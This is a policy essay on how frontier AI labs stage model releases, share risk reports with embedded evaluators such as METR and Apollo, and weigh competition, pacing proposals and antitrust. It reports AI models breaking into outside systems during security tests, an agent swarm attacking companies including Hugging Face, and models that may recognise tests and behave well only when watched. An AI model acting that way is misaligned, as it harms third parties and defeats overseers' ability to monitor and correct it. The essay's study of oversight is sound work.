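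Anthropic's argument depends heavily on its third claim, that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unnoticed. If this is wrong, the sixth claim gives limited reassurance, because Anthropic thinks a catastrophe would then be only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The third claim rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic says two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they could make it very unlikely, but only if they are largely independent. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them might undermine several lines of evidence at once, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its argument.

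In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

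This last doubt bears on the fifth test. If the methods would have given the same reassuring results for a more dangerous model, Anthropic might have released that model too. The main reason for METR's agreement will also weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

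OpenAI published its assessment of Astra only two days before the release. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Outsiders can tell fairly precisely from the definition of Critical what triggers this requirement. But the framework leaves OpenAI to decide when the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

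The framework is clearer about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. To judge whether this arrangement works, outsiders most need to know how often the committee or the advisory group objected. Two such objections became public through the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, cites testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model.

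Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while assessing Astra, which was nearing the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original version, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

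*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation decides what risk it will accept before it analyses the risk. A lab that changes the criteria partway through can fit them to the model it wants to release, even if it acts in good faith. But keeping an obsolete rule would not have been safer. OpenAI could have addressed both concerns by publishing how Astra fared under the old and new rules.

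### What outsiders learn, and when

Suppose a lab lets its staff start using a model in February and starts selling it in June. In February, the public can already read the lab's safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and review every year. During the spring, California officials receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. In June, the public gets a report on the model, and the EU's regulators get a more detailed one under the code of practice. For the four months before the sale, only the California officials receive legally required information about this model.

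Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act requires summaries similar to SB 53's but lacks its protections for whistleblowers. When a summary is confidential, a lab employee may be the only person able to notice that it is wrong. In the EU, California and New York, the lab decides which changes to a model are large enough to matter. Regulators in other industries get involved earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing on people.

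In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties in California and the EU. It covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, but it covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Outsiders therefore still depend largely on what the company publishes voluntarily to learn its rules for staff use.

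Incident reports can reveal failures that a lab's risk assessment missed, but only after someone at the lab finds them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models acted as though they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

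It missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, before METR had examined them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A legal deadline of 15 days or 72 hours would not have brought the January incident to light any sooner, because nobody at the company knew about it until preparing for an outside review led staff to it.

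### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses harm during internal use and reveals little about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can examine both.

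Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead study the private information and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require some redactions.

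The first results came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

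The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of what Anthropic believed.

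METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so making the rule public isn't enough to settle the fourth test.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and how far METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but readers still have to trust METR on the central estimate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned about this before the review appeared. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed how to keep them, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field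 can't develop such standards if it has to rely on judgments that others can't examine.

Embedded evaluators and public evidence can complement each other, and the 1.97 figure is an example of what evaluators can add. But when Anthropic removes commercially sensitive evidence, other researchers lose the chance to find mistakes in METR's work as well as in Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's four assessors

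Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
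| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar faults | Can't publish results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under its rule on conversations, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

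Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and will give the board's Safety and Security Committee a complete copy of its findings. The committee will therefore learn about any problems Transluce finds in the unreleased model it studies, but the public won't. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

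Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

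A dispute over access broke out within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The original plan gave six Apollo staff four months to study training, testing and internal use, so if Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to answer most of its questions. The public learned of the disagreement in early December, well before Apollo was due to finish, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

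### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

During research, the model trains without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model that took ten actions a second could take up to 350 in that time, so the system relies on the barriers holding until the output stops. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For outside users, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and larger-scale misalignment.

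The review before staff use would fill a gap by making someone responsible for deciding whether a model's tests are adequate. OpenAI's earlier tests, for instance, missed the failures that led it to suspend its long-running model, though a review could have missed them too.

OpenAI also wants labs to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case for a model's containment might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitoring would catch an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Each claim would need its own tests. A safety case suits the fifth test well because it identifies the claims a decision depends on, and if a claim fails, the decision should change.

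OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

To learn from a company's internal reviews, outsiders would need at least a summary of each one, including any objections and the reasons for overruling them. Apollo's assessment could help because it tests specific claims, such as the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether an unfavourable finding would stop a model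 from moving to the next stage.

### Does staging make decisions more open?

A lab that stages a model's release makes several decisions instead of one large one, and can publish a reason for each, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Outsiders can then compare each decision with the evidence from the previous stage.

But a limited release leaves fewer people able to check the lab's claims about the model. Suppose each organisation that seriously examines a false claim has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 10,000 organisations examine the claim, at least one will almost certainly expose it. With 200, roughly the number in Glasswing by June, the chance that at least one would do so is still 87%. But Glasswing's partners joined to find flaws in software, and few had a reason to test what Anthropic had published about the model's behaviour. If only five tested it, the chance would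 fall to about 5%.

Staging makes decisions more open if the lab publishes its reasons at each step and includes in each release some people whose job is to check those reasons. Reserving ten places in a limited release for independent researchers would be a small burden on a lab and would hardly increase the risk of misuse. The researchers would also need the right to publish unfavourable results without losing access.

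That right matters most while only staff can use a model, because the public then has no other way to check what the lab reports. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI rules out publishing results at this stage. That rule seems stricter than necessary, since Anthropic let METR publish conclusions about a risk report that covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

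## Whether a staged release survives competition

Anthropic can keep Model 2 to itself for as long as it likes, but it can't stop another company from building and selling an equally capable model. A limited release protects people only until a rival releases a comparable model, someone leaks or steals a copy, or an open-weight model catches up. After that, attackers can get what they want elsewhere, even if the lab keeps its own restrictions in place.

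### The 23 days after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten runs, and no earlier model had finished at all. On 30 April, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) added that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of other hacking exercises. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. On these tests, the defenders in Project Glasswing had a clear lead over the public for 23 days at most.

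The real lead may have lasted longer. Each model had only ten runs, so the true success rate could be from 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview. The simulated network also had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped ordinary customers from using GPT-5.5 for such an attack, which would have left defenders with some advantage after 30 April.

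Catching up is hard to date exactly, because a model's performance depends partly on how much is spent running it. The models in the institute's tests got further the more text they were allowed to process, up to 100 million tokens per run. An attacker with an older model can therefore make up some of the difference by paying for longer runs.

The institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, so a rival can match a restricted model's hacking ability without aiming to. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that rate. A rival with half the leader's capability would need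 eight months to reach the leader's present level at the earlier rate, but less than five at the later one. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, though the head start would end as soon as the first of them did.

Open-weight models usually arrive later but do more to end a stage, because anyone can train away their safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate covers general ability, and the lag in hacking ability may differ. Restricting access to a model can lengthen the lag, because developers often improve cheaper models by training them on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), which they can't do without querying the stronger model.

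These intervals matter most for software security. Twenty-three days is about a seventh of the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues found best for two flaws, while a three-month lag would cover just over half of it. Three months would also have been enough for the US executive order that followed Mythos Preview, which took 56 days, but not for a law like the EU's AI Act. Competition makes little difference for workers, because it takes about 17 years for half of those in an exposed occupation to leave it, and no lab has proposed a stage nearly that long.

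### What a lab gains and loses by waiting

A lab that delays a release loses sales. It may also permanently lose customers who build their software around a rival's model, and it learns less about how people use its own. In return, it reduces the chance of an accident that would bring lawsuits, new regulation and a bad reputation.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose two labs have equally good models, and each can either stage its release over three months or sell to everyone at once. The table gives invented profits for one lab, minus the expected cost of accidents.

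| | Rival stages | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab stages** | 8 | 3 |
| **Lab releases at once** | 10 | 6 |

Each lab earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release at once and earn 6 each, though they would have earned 8 each if both had staged their releases.

Now suppose a lab gains *R* in reputation whenever it stages. If *R* is above 3, staging is better whatever the rival does. If *R* is between 2 and 3, staging is better only if the rival stages too, so each lab needs some way of knowing what the other will do. A fine of *R* for releasing too early would have the same effect.

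Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the reputational gain is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because companies compete intensely for researchers.

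Anthropic's conduct in 2026 doesn't fit a simple prisoner's dilemma. It kept the public from using any Mythos-class model for 40 days after the institute's result for GPT-5.5, and it has never put the full model on general sale. It could wait partly because it was selling its Opus models to everyone and Mythos Preview to partners at a high price. Competition weakened the protection the staged release gave but did not lead Anthropic to abandon it.

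Three years earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) had named "acceleration risk" as a concern, meaning that a release could set off a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad habits and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to the launch would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also noted that quiet publicity has limited effect when a product lets people do something obviously new, and called its forecasting method experimental.

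The forecast addressed a harm of public release that isn't reflected in a lab's own profits. A limited release should reduce this harm, but rivals still learn what is possible when the lab announces it. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products there, and a well-publicised model that foreign customers can't buy might raise that demand further.

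### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it "adjust" its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took this to mean that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, warned in response to the clause that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

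In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before loosening a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause has a reasonable defence. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict limits on OpenAI's version prevent few crimes and may send honest customers to the less careful company. But this holds only if the two models are close substitutes, and OpenAI's might be cheaper or better at some step of an attack. OpenAI itself would also judge how much risk it was adding. A promise to keep stronger safeguards than a careless competitor is weak if that competitor has almost none. If every lab adopted the same clause, the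 least careful lab could lower the standard for all.

The conditions at least make an adjustment visible. A company without them would face the same pressure and might give in quietly, for instance by interpreting test results more generously.

### Four Gemini models in seven weeks

Limited releases can also overlap within a single company. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that rate of about one model every two weeks, if Google had given each a six-week limited release, selected users would have had about three restricted models at a time. A security team that had spent two weeks searching its code with one model would have had to decide whether to start again with the next. Google would also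 have had to set the terms for each new model before learning much from the previous one.

Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, went only to selected users at first. On 28 October it took first place on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 17 November, two publicly released models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places. Carbon's selected users therefore had the highest-ranked model for less than three weeks. The index covers general ability, so Carbon may have kept an advantage in particular fields.

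### "Pacing the Frontier"

If competition shortens everyone's stages, the labs could agree to slow down together or ask governments to require it. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

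The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI helped shape the wording and said in a company statement that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, argues for preparing early because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will either fail or have to use much worse methods.

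On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for labs to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. He now believed an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

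Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay's direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

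### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs. The law would also let the government block training or releases, and would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

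The wait would apply to a step that most staged releases leave alone, a lab's use of its own model for research. How far it would slow progress depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose the new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as they could with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, they keep working with the old model, so they lose only the extra speed. The next model then arrives later by

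*w* · (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows research only slightly while models help a little, and slows it more as they take over more of the work. Even if a new model could build its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. But if each model only doubled the speed of research, it would take eight generations to gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

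Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, shorter than under the rule it wants for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on labs to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic had also put off the first large phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. So a lab can slow down alone to some extent, but Anthropic's choice suggests it isn't willing to go as far as its proposed rule on its own.

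Other leaders agreed that the industry needs limits, but not on which ones. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Thresholds can be adapted to how dangerous a model is better than a fixed waiting period can, but it is much easier to check whether a lab has waited the required time.

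### Regulatory capture

The presidential adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments, while companies that make many small custom models can't. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, and 20% for one that brings in $50 million.

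Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models. That would exempt small models that users can download and alter, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous. Sacks proposed a fairer test in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and Anthropic has since partly done so.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already follows. But Karpf wants tougher government enforcement than Amodei proposed in September, whereas Sacks fears the burden of regulation. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good one, but the suspicion of self-interest gives legislators a reason to take advice from people who don't work for the labs and to check whether the rule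 would also constrain Anthropic.

### Checking compliance

Enforcing a 90-day wait requires finding out whether a lab's researchers are using the new model too early. The line between allowed and forbidden uses is unclear. If an engineer asks the new model why a program that loads training data keeps crashing, the answer helps to build the next model, though only slightly. An evaluator would have to search a great many such conversations. Anthropic's search for break-ins during security tests covered about 481 million transcripts.

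Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verification and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf also doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them and may later want jobs at the same company. A law with public funding for evaluators would address some of this criticism, but under the voluntary arrangements a lab can still limit or end evaluators' access.

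### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which may include a promise among competitors to delay their products. Under *coordinated pausing*, a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, a lab would pause when tests show that its model is dangerous and notify the others, which would also pause until the model met safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines versions of this scheme and finds little legal risk if each lab decides for itself to pause, but more if the labs sign a contract to do so.

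Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit, filed within days of Amodei's first essay, claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. A plaintiff can cite public statements of agreement as initial evidence, though they don't prove a secret deal.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom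 from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse".

Labs may not need a broad antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because it doesn't directly restrict what customers can buy. A law that required every lab to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the labs wouldn't have to make an agreement with each other. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no such law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

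### Labs in other countries

An American law would not bind a lab in China. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, and warns that slowing more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. If American labs led by six months and a 90-day wait delayed each generation by 45 days, their lead would be gone after four generations, provided Chinese labs kept their pace.

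That assumption may be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from if those models were released later. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But if a Chinese lab published the weights of a model as capable as one American labs were still restricting, anyone could download it, and the American staged release would offer very little protection.

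The United States and China have begun with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a more modest step than agreeing on common release dates. Each government could use it to warn the other of an accident, but not to verify when a lab starts using a new model. Verification would require China, and presumably the United States, to admit inspectors or share records of their labs' work.
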